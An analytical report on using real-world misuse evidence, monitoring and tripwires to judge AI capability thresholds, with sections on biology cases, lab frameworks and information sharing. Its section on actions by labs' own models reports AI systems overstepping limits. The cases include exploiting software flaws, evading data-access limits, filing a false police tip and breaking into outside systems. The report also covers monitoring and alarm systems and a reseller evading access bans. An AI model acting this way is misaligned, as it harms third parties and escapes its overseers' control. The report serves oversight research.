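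In the first case, a classifier blocked a May 2026 request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous, although similar work can also help with vaccines. Anthropic was particularly concerned because the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Later, the platform sent other companies' models biology requests that Claude would probably refuse.

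Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on avian influenza. Anthropic's classifiers kept this work off its stronger models. In a third case, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for a reseller's customer. The application was about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, and the classifiers allowed it because it focused on weakening a virus.

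The last two cases involved toxins. The classifiers largely let this work through by design, because they are meant to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. One of the researchers asked Claude to describe the work vaguely in progress reports for a national programme. Anthropic banned both for using Claude from unsupported regions, so it did not need to prove that the research was dangerous.

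The cases are good evidence that logs can reveal research governments might not otherwise hear about, but much weaker evidence that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people with basic training, and these users were working scientists. The higher threshold requires a model to replace a scarce specialist, and drafting a grant application falls well short of that. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not regard its cases as a sign that an attack using Claude is imminent.

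Even complete logs may not reveal what research is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. Most of its thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work. If an AI company had read everything they wrote, it might have found no stated plan to harm anyone.

Waiting for clearer signals is unsafe in biology for other reasons too. Very few people try to make biological weapons, so a long period without known attempts is likely even after a model can help with them. Those who do try don't need to advertise on an open market, so analysts may find no prices, product reviews or customer complaints. Cybercriminals usually make many small attacks before a very large one, but the first successful biological attack could be a catastrophe. Doctors might also mistake it for a natural outbreak if the virus was already circulating. A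 suspicious case can therefore justify stronger safeguards, but a lack of cases is a poor reason to relax them.

Anthropic has acted on test results rather than waiting for an attack. In 2025, its tests clearly showed that models such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 could not give skilled users meaningful help with dangerous biological research. Its tests of more recent models no longer rule this out, so it gave Fable 5 stronger safeguards that restrict a wide range of biological questions, including some from legitimate researchers. It now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for vetted users, because a classifier cannot reliably detect a user's intent.

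### Actions by a lab's own models

Incidents caused by an AI acting autonomously require a different kind of monitoring because they may not involve a criminal. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around limits on its access to data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal and considered the cases significantly less severe than security incidents it had reported earlier.

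*Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited purchases, personal data and anything destructive, but not submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved killing, Claude wrote in a Philadelphia police form that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

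Claude sent the false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about it for 72 days, until Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

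The police department and Anthropic both had a record of the tip all along, but the department's copy had gone to spam and Anthropic had not yet looked for this kind of action in its logs. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's less capable models, so the incident is weak evidence about whether any model has reached an autonomy threshold. But it shows that a model's effect on the outside world can go unnoticed by its developer for more than two months.

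More serious incidents have also gone unnoticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and the company did not discover the fourth until August, seven months after it happened.

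Anthropic then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The result is reassuring, but it depends on the initial scan detecting internet access and on one Claude model identifying what another did wrong.

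Other organisations have had similar problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs of AISI's cyber evaluation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models from hacking Hugging Face.

To catch such actions early, labs need to record what their models do on outside systems, including network connections, logins and submitted forms, and check those records while the model is still running. People who receive unexpected messages or traffic can help only if they can identify the source and know where to report it. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch this behavior.

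## Setting an alarm level and a response

Even good monitoring achieves little if nobody has decided how to respond to what it finds. A tripwire is an observable sign, chosen in advance, that triggers an agreed response. The IWF had such a sign, realistic AI-generated abuse images, but no agreed response to it.

### The parts of a tripwire

A tripwire starts with an indicator, a quantity that somebody measures repeatedly because it should change when a model crosses a threshold. It also needs a baseline, which is the indicator's usual value and how much that value varies by chance. The alarm level is the value that triggers action. A named person or team then decides whether the alarm is genuine, and everyone involved has already agreed on the response. Otherwise, people who would lose money from a restriction can argue about it after the alarm has gone off.

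OpenAI runs a tripwire of this kind for its own models, and extended it after one of them broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that check a model's internal activity as it generates each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

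The table compares this system with an invented example of a tripwire that uses evidence from crime.

| Part | OpenAI's internal alarm | Invented example for zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards | Confirmed cases of criminals building zero-day exploits with a publicly available model |
| Baseline | None stated | One case in the previous year |
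| Alarm level | A likely violation of a critical security boundary | Two cases in three months |
| Who decides | Safety, security and research teams | A named executive at the developer, advised by an outside expert |
| Response | Pause unless the teams show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | Retest the model within a week using the attackers' software, and restrict exploit work unless the retest shows that the model contributed little |

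Both examples put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry on as before. The deadlines differ because a lab can inspect its own model immediately, while investigators may need weeks to confirm how a criminal built an exploit. Constant monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that it uses roughly 20% as much as the activity it monitors.

Developers can act on an alarm before they are certain that a model is dangerous. When OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its model Astra might be Critical, it paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of it as an agent. If OpenAI had waited to confirm the rating, Astra would have gone another 25 days without these controls. But OpenAI based this alarm on lab evaluations and expert judgment, and did not cite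 any evidence from crime.

OpenAI had also fixed only part of its response in advance. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out those safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, but continued with smaller ones. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether this was the halt the framework required, because OpenAI was still defining the safeguards when the alarm came.

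### Counting advertisements for AI-powered crime

Dupont, whose team studied AI discussions on elite forums in 2025, suggests tracking the share of malicious products and services that sellers say use AI (Help Net Security, *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*). He argues that sellers are unlikely to hide their use of AI, because advertising it helps them compete. If the share passed certain levels, analysts could say with more confidence that criminals had moved from experiments to industrial use. Dupont does not say what the levels should be, and he warns that "advertising does not mean adoption".

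A share is a better indicator than the raw counts of AI discussion that threat intelligence companies publish. It stays the same if the whole market doubles in size, and members who argue about AI news do not affect it unless they are also selling something.

The main weakness of this indicator is that sellers' reason for not hiding AI also encourages them to exaggerate it. Suppose that sellers advertise 100 of 1,000 products as using AI, and 60 really do. A year later, after a wave of publicity, they advertise 300 of 1,000 that way. The indicator has tripled, but the number that really use AI is still 60. Exaggeration probably varies with fashion, so false alarms would be most likely just after a famous model came out. Constant exaggeration would matter less, because the share would still rise and fall with real use.

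The share could also fall while adoption continues. Once most spam tools use AI, mentioning it no longer helps a seller stand out. Forum discussion of AI-written web articles may have declined for a similar reason.

Analysts would also have to count distinct products rather than advertisements, because reposts can inflate the AI share of a market. If 100 of a market's 1,000 products are AI products and one seller reposts an AI advertisement 100 times, the market appears to have 200 AI products out of 1,100, a share of 18% instead of 10%. Counting distinct products is difficult when sellers reuse famous names. WormGPT made up 26% of the mentions of criminal AI products in Dupont's study, almost two years after the original service had closed.

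Investigators could correct for exaggeration by testing a random sample of the advertised products. If 20% of the advertised tools contained working AI one year and 40% the next, the real supply would have doubled even if the share of advertisements stayed flat. Buying the tools would give money to criminals, so the testing is more suitable for police than for academics.

Even an accurate share would show how widely AI had spread, not what the best models can do. A tool that rewords spam counts the same as one that finds zero-days. Separate shares for fraud, malware and exploit tools would help, but there may be too few exploit tools to show a trend. Dupont's indicator is therefore reasonable for warning banks about new scams, but a poor basis for deciding whether Astra or a similar model has reached a Critical threshold.

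Dupont also suggests watching for sudden growth in scam reports, intercepted phishing messages and new accounts on platforms that scammers use, especially if the activity is highly coordinated. He expects criminals to benefit from AI sooner in fraud than in malware, partly because individuals have less protection than organisations. These signals are closer to harm than advertisements are, but a large call centre staffed by people can also produce a coordinated surge.

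### Confirmed incidents and uplift

Confirmed misuse is stronger evidence because an investigator has established that somebody used a model. Guru and colleagues built an indicator of this kind of misuse from 832 banned Claude accounts, although the missing totals make the trend hard to interpret. To check whether their risk score depended too heavily on judgments of each user's technical skill, they removed that component. The six highest-risk users stayed in the same order, and the full ranking hardly changed.

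Anthropic responded to the results by expanding its detection of the techniques that high-risk users favoured and beginning to develop ways to detect attacks that a model runs by itself. The study was not a tripwire, however, because Anthropic chose these measures after seeing the figures.

Lateral movement between a victim's systems would be a reasonable indicator for an alarm, because it distinguished high-risk users in the study. Over the year, 54 users sought Claude's help with it, or about 4.5 a month. If cases occur independently and at a steady rate, an alarm set at twice the monthly average, or nine users, would go off falsely in about one month out of 25, or about once every two years. An alarm set at twice the quarterly average would go off falsely in fewer than one quarter in 1,000, but it could go off up to three months later.

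Uplift is the closest of these measures to what capability thresholds describe, and the hardest to obtain. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found a few company thresholds that included a measurable amount of uplift. The AI company Magic's threshold included at least a tenfold fall in a malicious expert's cost of finding a new zero-day. OpenAI suggested in its first framework that a model could be high-risk if it doubled an attacker's productivity on key tasks, but dropped the figure in a later version.

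The measured uplift depends on what researchers compare the AI with. In a phishing experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, 54% of recipients clicked on links in messages from a fully automated AI system, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Human experts did about as well as the AI. The system therefore gave a large uplift to a careless spammer but did little for a skilled fraudster except save time.

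Underground monitoring can supply part of the comparison. The version of Meta's framework in the same review covers attacks that AI can automate for much less than criminals charge for the equivalent service. Meta needs to know those black-market prices to tell whether a model meets the condition.

| Indicator | What it shows best | What could make it misleading | Suitable first response |
|---|---|---|---|
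| Share of products advertised as using AI | What sellers think buyers want | Hype, repeated advertisements, or AI becoming too ordinary to mention | Test some products and warn likely targets |
| Rate of confirmed misuse | That criminals have used an ability | Better detection or a growing number of users | Retest the model and adjust its classifiers |
| Measured uplift | How much danger the model adds | The wrong comparison or an unrepresentative group of users | Reassess the model against its threshold |

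### How far one signal should change an estimate

No single indicator is reliable enough to settle the question. Bayes' rule is a standard formula in probability theory for calculating how much new evidence should change an estimate.

Suppose, for illustration, that analysts think there is a 5% chance that a model has crossed a cyber threshold. Each month, they look for a credible report of a criminal using the model to build a zero-day exploit. If the model has crossed the threshold, they have a 60% chance of finding such a report in a given month. If it has not, they still have a 10% chance, because some reports are wrong.

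Out of 1,000 situations like this, the model has crossed the threshold in 50, and the analysts see a report in 30 of them. It has not crossed the threshold in the other 950, but they see a report in 95 of those. Only 30 of the 125 reports are therefore correct, so one report raises the probability to 24%:

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.24

If every report set off an alarm, about three in four alarms would be false, even though the reports are six times as common when the threshold has been crossed as when it hasn't.

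A second independent report raises the probability to about 65%. Two reports are independent if the mistake behind one would not also produce the other. Logs from an AI company and files from a victim's network might qualify. A news article that repeats the company's announcement adds no evidence. Reports from two security firms that examined the same malware sample are partly independent.

| Evidence | Probability that the model has crossed the threshold |
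|---|---|
| None yet | 5% |
| One report | 24% |
| One report and an echo of it | 24% |
| One report and a partly independent one, twice as likely if the threshold has been crossed | 39% |
| Two independent reports | 65% |
| No report, if analysts would see one 60% of the time | 2.3% |
| No report, if analysts would see one 15% of the time | 4.7% |

The last two rows show why a lack of reports from the underground is often weak evidence that a model has not crossed the threshold. If the people with the ability work in private, analysts might see a report in only 15% of months after the model crosses the threshold, compared with 10% of months before. A month without a report then lowers the estimated probability that the model has crossed it from 5% to 4.7%.

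Quiet months are not independent evidence, because a group that hides in January will probably still be hiding in December. Treating them as independent can produce absurd confidence. With the 60% figure, twelve quiet months would then lower the probability to about three in a million.

The starting estimate also matters. The same report would raise a 1% estimate to about 6% and a 20% estimate to 60%, so two analysts who agree about the evidence can still disagree about the danger. They should write down their starting estimates before the report arrives, when they have less reason to adjust them to suit the conclusion they want.

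Nobody has measured the 60% and 10% rates for an AI threshold. The closest figures come from Almukaynizi's study of software flaws, and they imply that a dark-web mention was about six and a half times as likely for an exploited flaw as for an unexploited one. That is close to the sixfold difference assumed here, but exploited software flaws are much more common than AI threshold crossings.

A simple rule is to act when the probability that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds an alarm level, set at the cost of the response divided by the harm it would prevent if the model had crossed. A retest that costs a tenth as much as the harm it could prevent is worth doing above 10%, so one report is enough. If restricting legitimate customers costs half as much as the harm, the developer should wait until the probability passes 50%, which takes two independent reports. If the harm could be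 catastrophic, the alarm level can be so low that safeguards are worthwhile before any report arrives.

### Thresholds expressed as probabilities

Jackson and colleagues want to build this kind of reasoning into the thresholds. They object that companies treat danger as a yes-or-no question, so a model just below a threshold counts as safe and one just above it as risky. Many thresholds also depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant".

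Some companies compare a new model mainly with earlier AI models, which can hide a gradual increase in risk. If each of five models made attacks 20% more effective than the one before, no single step might seem alarming, but the fifth model would make attacks about two and a half times as effective as they were before the first.

The proposal uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence others. Each variable has several possible states, each with a probability. When new evidence changes one probability, a program recalculates the rest of the network.

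Researchers would break a threshold down into variables they can measure, then estimate the probabilities from tests, incident data and expert opinion. Where data are scarce, they can treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a set number of observations. For example, suppose experts estimate that 40% of phishing emails get past a filter, and the researchers count this as 8 of 20 messages getting through. If 8 of 80 real test messages then get through, the combined estimate is 16 out of 100, or 16%. More data would further reduce the experts' influence.

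Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with a threshold for changes in attackers' methods. A model would cross it if its knowledge, tool use and accessibility changed those methods too fast for defenders to cope, or produced a rapid or dramatic shift in the threats defenders face. For phishing, which is one part of the threshold, the network estimates how likely an employee is to open a malicious email, using variables including how well AI writes, how credible the messages are, who the attackers are and how well email filters work. Underground monitoring would supply other inputs, such as the prices and availability of criminal AI tools.

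A small invented network shows how the parts interact. Suppose attackers with a capable model write convincing messages 80% of the time, and other attackers 20% of the time. Filters let 10% of all messages through. Recipients click on 54% of the convincing messages that arrive and 12% of the others, which are the click rates from the phishing experiment.

If 20% of attackers have a capable model, about 2.5% of all messages succeed. If analysts then conclude from forums and logs that the share is 70%, their estimate of the success rate rises to 3.8%, which sets off an alarm set at 3%. A better filter that lets only 6% of messages through would bring the rate back down to 2.3%, although the model's ability has not changed. A threshold based only on ability would miss this effect.

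Researchers can also work backwards through a network from a successful attack to its most likely causes, or change one variable at a time to see which matters most. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing a network on past events, for example by checking whether it would have predicted the GTG-1002 campaign from earlier data.

The proposed method still lacks data. Jackson and colleagues built only small illustrative networks, and they acknowledge that there is no standard way to turn lab evaluation results into probabilities. Security companies may exaggerate threats that help them sell products, and experts disagree about dangers that nobody has yet seen. A network also becomes outdated unless somebody keeps revising both its structure and its numbers.

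Even with a probability, a company still needs a cut-off for deciding whether to restrict a model. Jackson and colleagues accept that society has to decide how much risk is intolerable, and that somebody must specify which results trigger which actions. The advantage of a probability is that critics could see whether they disagree about the model's ability, the strength of defences or the acceptable level of harm.

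### What AI labs have promised

Under current frameworks, companies can use real-world evidence to assess risk, but they usually decide for themselves how to respond. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows risk assessments to draw on monitoring after release, market analyses and investigations of serious incidents. It also lists threat intelligence as one way OpenAI identifies whether a model needs more safeguards.

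One clause comes close to a tripwire. When OpenAI accepts the risks of a model, it records its reasons, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". One such condition could be criminals selling a jailbreak that reliably defeats the model's cyber safeguards. But the clause doesn't require the conditions to be measurable, and it doesn't specify a response if they occur.

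OpenAI also has a plan for responding to safety incidents, which it may learn about from users, regulators, the press or activity outside its own products. Its teams investigate the incident and, if necessary, contain it. The plan commits OpenAI to a process, but not to any particular restriction.

The same document is OpenAI's public summary of its safety framework under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under EU rules to consider updating its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must revise them if further training changes a model's abilities or new integrations increase the risk. These documents show only how OpenAI applies the Code, and other companies may apply it differently. Six months is also a long time between reviews when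 open-weight models may catch up in two to seven months.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers test results and, where appropriate, other evidence that Anthropic considered. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. New evidence of crime involving an existing model does not by itself require this extra analysis.

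The policy also has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its four categories are known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Still, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, notes that cyber ability was the biggest reason for changes in that report. A wave of attacks run by Claude could therefore lead Anthropic to act under its other policies without crossing any threshold in this one.

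Anthropic does base its threshold for automated AI research on real-world observation. A model crosses it if AI progress becomes twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly, automation is a plausible cause, and the acceleration seems likely to continue. This specifies an indicator, a baseline and an alarm level. OpenAI's 2025 framework had a similar measure, which required a generation's worth of improvement to take a fifth as long as in 2024, sustained for several months. Both companies could be more specific here because they have detailed records of their own progress, whereas they have no comparable record of all the crimes that people commit with AI.

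Other companies' policies also cover the period after release. METR's 2025 survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists timelines for repeating evaluations, including after deployment, and conditions for halting development. Repeating a lab evaluation can reveal that a better scaffold has made a model more dangerous, but it doesn't show how people use the model outside the lab.

None of these clauses commits a company to a specific action when a specific sign appears in the outside world. Labs often act on such evidence voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, says it used what it learned from every case in its September 2026 report to strengthen its safeguards. A prior commitment would matter most when the response is expensive, such as withdrawing a popular model or blocking paying customers.

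### Whether field evidence comes too late

A tripwire that depends on crime goes off only after somebody has misused a model or tried to. OpenAI's framework calls past deployments an important source of information, but adds that new kinds of severe harm may require safeguards before anyone has suffered them. The delay is a decisive objection to relying on such a tripwire for biological weapons, where waiting for a first attack would be too dangerous, and a strong objection for open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall.

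*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* offers a partial reply. People will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse, and a company can withdraw a model offered only through an API. This is often true of fraud and cybercrime, where an early case can lead to better safeguards before most criminals learn the method. But AI can shorten the time between small-scale and large-scale misuse. The extortionist linked to ShinyHunters hit dozens of companies within two days, so the first case investigators notice may already be large.

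Field evidence can also correct the tests for later models. Suppose a model completes 5% of a set of attacks with the lab's own agent software, but 30% with software recovered from a criminal's server. The discovery comes too late to affect that model's release, but it shows that the lab's testing method underestimates what models can do, and the lab can use the better software to test the next one. The Hugging Face break-in similarly led OpenAI to extend its monitoring to much more of its training and testing.

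This kind of correction would be useful where tests leave the danger unclear. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of Anthropic's February 2026 announcement, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Models could pass the readily available tests of biological knowledge, but the evidence was too weak to make a strong public case that the risk was high. Evidence from real projects could reduce this ambiguity before any attack by showing where people still got stuck despite a model's help.

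Real-world evidence could also show that a safeguard is unnecessary, which matters because safeguards inconvenience legitimate users. Anthropic accidentally ran such a test when it left its biological weapons filters off for some of its contractors' conversations with Claude, a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors deliberately testing the model's safety. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

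The result is good evidence that the gap did little harm, but it does little to show that the filters are unnecessary. Few contractors were likely to want a biological weapon, so Anthropic would probably have found nothing even if Claude could have helped someone make one. Finding no misuse would be stronger evidence if many people with a motive to misuse the model had known that the filters were off. A company could approximate those conditions for ordinary fraud by relaxing a safeguard for a random group of users and checking whether misuse rose. Doing the same with biological weapons would be reckless, because a single mistake could be irreversible.

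## Who holds the data and how it is shared

Anthropic could check its contractors' conversations because it had stored them. It cannot search its rivals' logs or read what victims tell the police. A tripwire that depends on evidence from crime would need data from several kinds of organisation, each with its own reasons for keeping most of it private.

### What each holder can release

| Holder | What it has | What it can usually release | Why it withholds the rest |
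|---|---|---|---|
| AI labs | Customers' requests, the model's answers and account details | Descriptions of cases, totals and attackers' internet addresses | Customers' privacy, legal risk and the danger of teaching attackers to avoid detection |
| Security firms | Forum collections, malware samples and records of clients' incidents | Summaries and technical indicators | They sell the data, owe clients confidentiality and need to protect their sources |
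| Police | Seized devices, chat records and victims' statements | Annual totals and evidence presented in court | Trials, open investigations and victims' privacy |
| Academic archives | Copies of forum posts and chat messages | The data itself, to researchers who accept the access terms | Legal and ethical limits on identifying people |

Conversations with a model are the most informative of these records and among the hardest to share. In a report on detecting AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) point out that chat logs and a model's written reasoning may count as regulated personal information. A hacker's conversation may also contain passwords or medical records stolen from victims, so a lab that passed it on would spread the stolen data further.

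Labs can often share less than the full conversation. Secure multi-party computation uses cryptography to let several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their own data. Two labs could use it to find out which payment cards appear on both their lists of banned accounts, without learning anything else about each other's customers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend exploring such methods, but they help only if the labs already know what to compare.

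Security firms also have to protect their sources. If an analyst has joined a forum with 50 members and the firm publishes a post word for word, the administrators will know that one of the 50 is leaking. A paraphrase is safer, but outsiders cannot check it. Incident reports raise a similar problem, because a client may not want anyone to know about a break-in.

Findings from academic archives are the easiest to check. Hughes et al. and Paladini et al. both used CrimeBB, so other researchers with access can test their conclusions against the same posts. But an academic licence may not cover an AI company using the archive to monitor its own models, and the archive contains no provider logs.

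### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main channel between AI labs is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit organisation that the industry supports. Its six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced models. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out three categories:

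- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a new jailbreak.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The definition of "threats" covers attacks on AI models, but does not clearly cover attacks that criminals carry out with them. Stealing a model's files fits the definition, while using Claude to break into a hospital fits less well, although it might count under another category if it involved a new jailbreak or revealed a dangerous ability. GTG-1002, the espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the tactical work, would probably qualify as evidence of a capability of concern. An ordinary romance scam probably would not qualify under any category.

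In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that member companies had shared the information the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also developed guidance and test data for handling biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The update gives no numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how many warnings the companies exchanged, how quickly, or whether one company supplied most of them. Keeping the jailbreaks secret is sensible because attackers could use them, but publishing totals and typical delays would carry much less risk.

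Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief published in May, adds that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but does not describe them. It lists what members may do with shared information, including improving their safeguards, detection systems and model evaluations. A lab that learned of a criminal's attack software from a rival could therefore use that information to retest its own model. The brief does not suggest that a lab would have to do so. The Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments.

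Press reports in April 2026 described American labs cooperating to stop the copying of their models. Meserole (2026), who runs the Forum, explained the security case for this to Congress in June in *The AI Security Landscape*, warning that copied models lack the original's safeguards. Copying also takes business from the labs, so they all gain from stopping it. Crimes committed with their own products are more embarrassing to disclose, so cooperation on copying is weak evidence that labs would be as open about those crimes.

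### Sharing, reporting and response

The May brief distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is an ongoing, usually voluntary exchange to which all sides contribute. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority after a particular event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is containing the harm and recovering from it.

A lab that discovers a criminal has used its model to build a zero-day exploit might tell other labs about the jailbreak, notify a regulator, ban the account, and warn the software's maker. Doing one of these does not guarantee the others. The regulator could have nobody qualified to act on the notice, and another lab could learn about the jailbreak but leave its own model unchanged.

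The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing scheme can trigger a legal duty to report. It therefore prefers voluntary channels for near misses and early signs of danger, with mandatory reports only for events that meet a precise definition. This should encourage frankness, but it also leaves companies free to withhold the early signs that a tripwire most depends on. Broader reporting duties would fall on the Forum's members, so they have an interest in keeping the definition narrow. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting.

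One compromise would be to keep the details of early cases confidential and bar regulators from using them to punish the lab involved, while requiring every lab to report its case totals regularly. Labs could then discuss failed safeguards candidly with their rivals, and the totals would still show a tenfold rise in serious misuse.

### US government channels

The US government has set up or planned several ways to share information about AI and cybersecurity. None yet collects reports of AI misuse in a form that could support a capability threshold.

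| Channel | Purpose | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, 2025 | Explains how to share AI-related incidents and flaws with CISA | Voluntary guidance |
| AI-ISAC, planned in 2025 | Would let AI companies and the government exchange threat information | Draft memo in February 2026, with no launch date |
| ANCHOR-CI, July 2026 | Coordinates CISA's work with operators of essential services | Established |
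| Gold Eagle, July 2026 | Confirms software flaws and helps to distribute fixes | Operating, with voluntary participation |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Coordinates the government's work with industry and civil society on AI security | Discussed ways to encourage reports of AI-powered attacks in November |

CISA developed the playbook with about 150 AI specialists, who worked through two simulated incidents. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily share information and what CISA may do with it, but it does not require them to report incidents.

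The AI-ISAC could be more useful for early warning. An ISAC (information sharing and analysis centre) is a hub where organisations, usually in the same industry, pool evidence about attacks. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for one dedicated to AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, AI companies would probably use it to compare threats and brief the government, which could then warn other businesses. But Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported in February 2026 that a CISA official called the plan a "pre-decisional memo" and could give no completion date. The government was also trying not to duplicate groups that companies already run. In May, Mittelsteadt and colleagues still called the centre a proposal.

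President Trump's executive order of June 2 told the Treasury to work with CISA and other agencies to form a different body (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). This clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute fixes. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on July 14, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*.

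Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported the next day on what appears to be the same initiative, a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share flaws that AI had found. The White House said that developers of open-source models were taking part but did not name them.

Reports reach Gold Eagle through VINCE, an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University. Software sorts the reports and removes duplicates, and the university's CERT Coordination Center can then work with the makers of the affected software on a fix. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, advises companies to keep using other channels to report attacks in progress. If a lab caught a criminal using its model to exploit a new flaw, it could report the flaw to Gold Eagle, but the clearinghouse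 has no stated role in recording who used the model or how much the model helped.

The same order set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days of early access, both of which add to the evidence from evaluations. It also told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Those prosecutions could eventually produce detailed case files, but the order did not require anyone to compare them with the test results.

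In February, CISA was replacing a 2006 framework for communicating with operators of essential services. The old framework had no explicit focus on cybersecurity, and CISA wanted the new one to allow working groups on particular subjects. In July, Edwards (2026) reported in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* that the agency had established ANCHOR-CI to expand information sharing. This appears to be the replacement, and one of its working groups could in principle study AI misuse.

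The newest body, the Super Intelligence Force, does not seem to include CISA, however. Trump announced it in early October to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of essential services and civil society. Geller (2026) noted the agency's absence in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. In November, experts told Geller that the group could struggle to work with essential services without CISA (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

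The closest step towards collecting evidence of misuse came later that month. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, says the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Victims seldom know whether an attacker used AI, so these reports would be most useful if labs could check them against their own logs.

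### Legal protection for sharing

American companies that share cyber-threat data rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects them from some lawsuits, competition claims and regulatory action when they share signs of an attack or ways to stop it. The act expired in 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that the latest extension runs until December 11, 2026.

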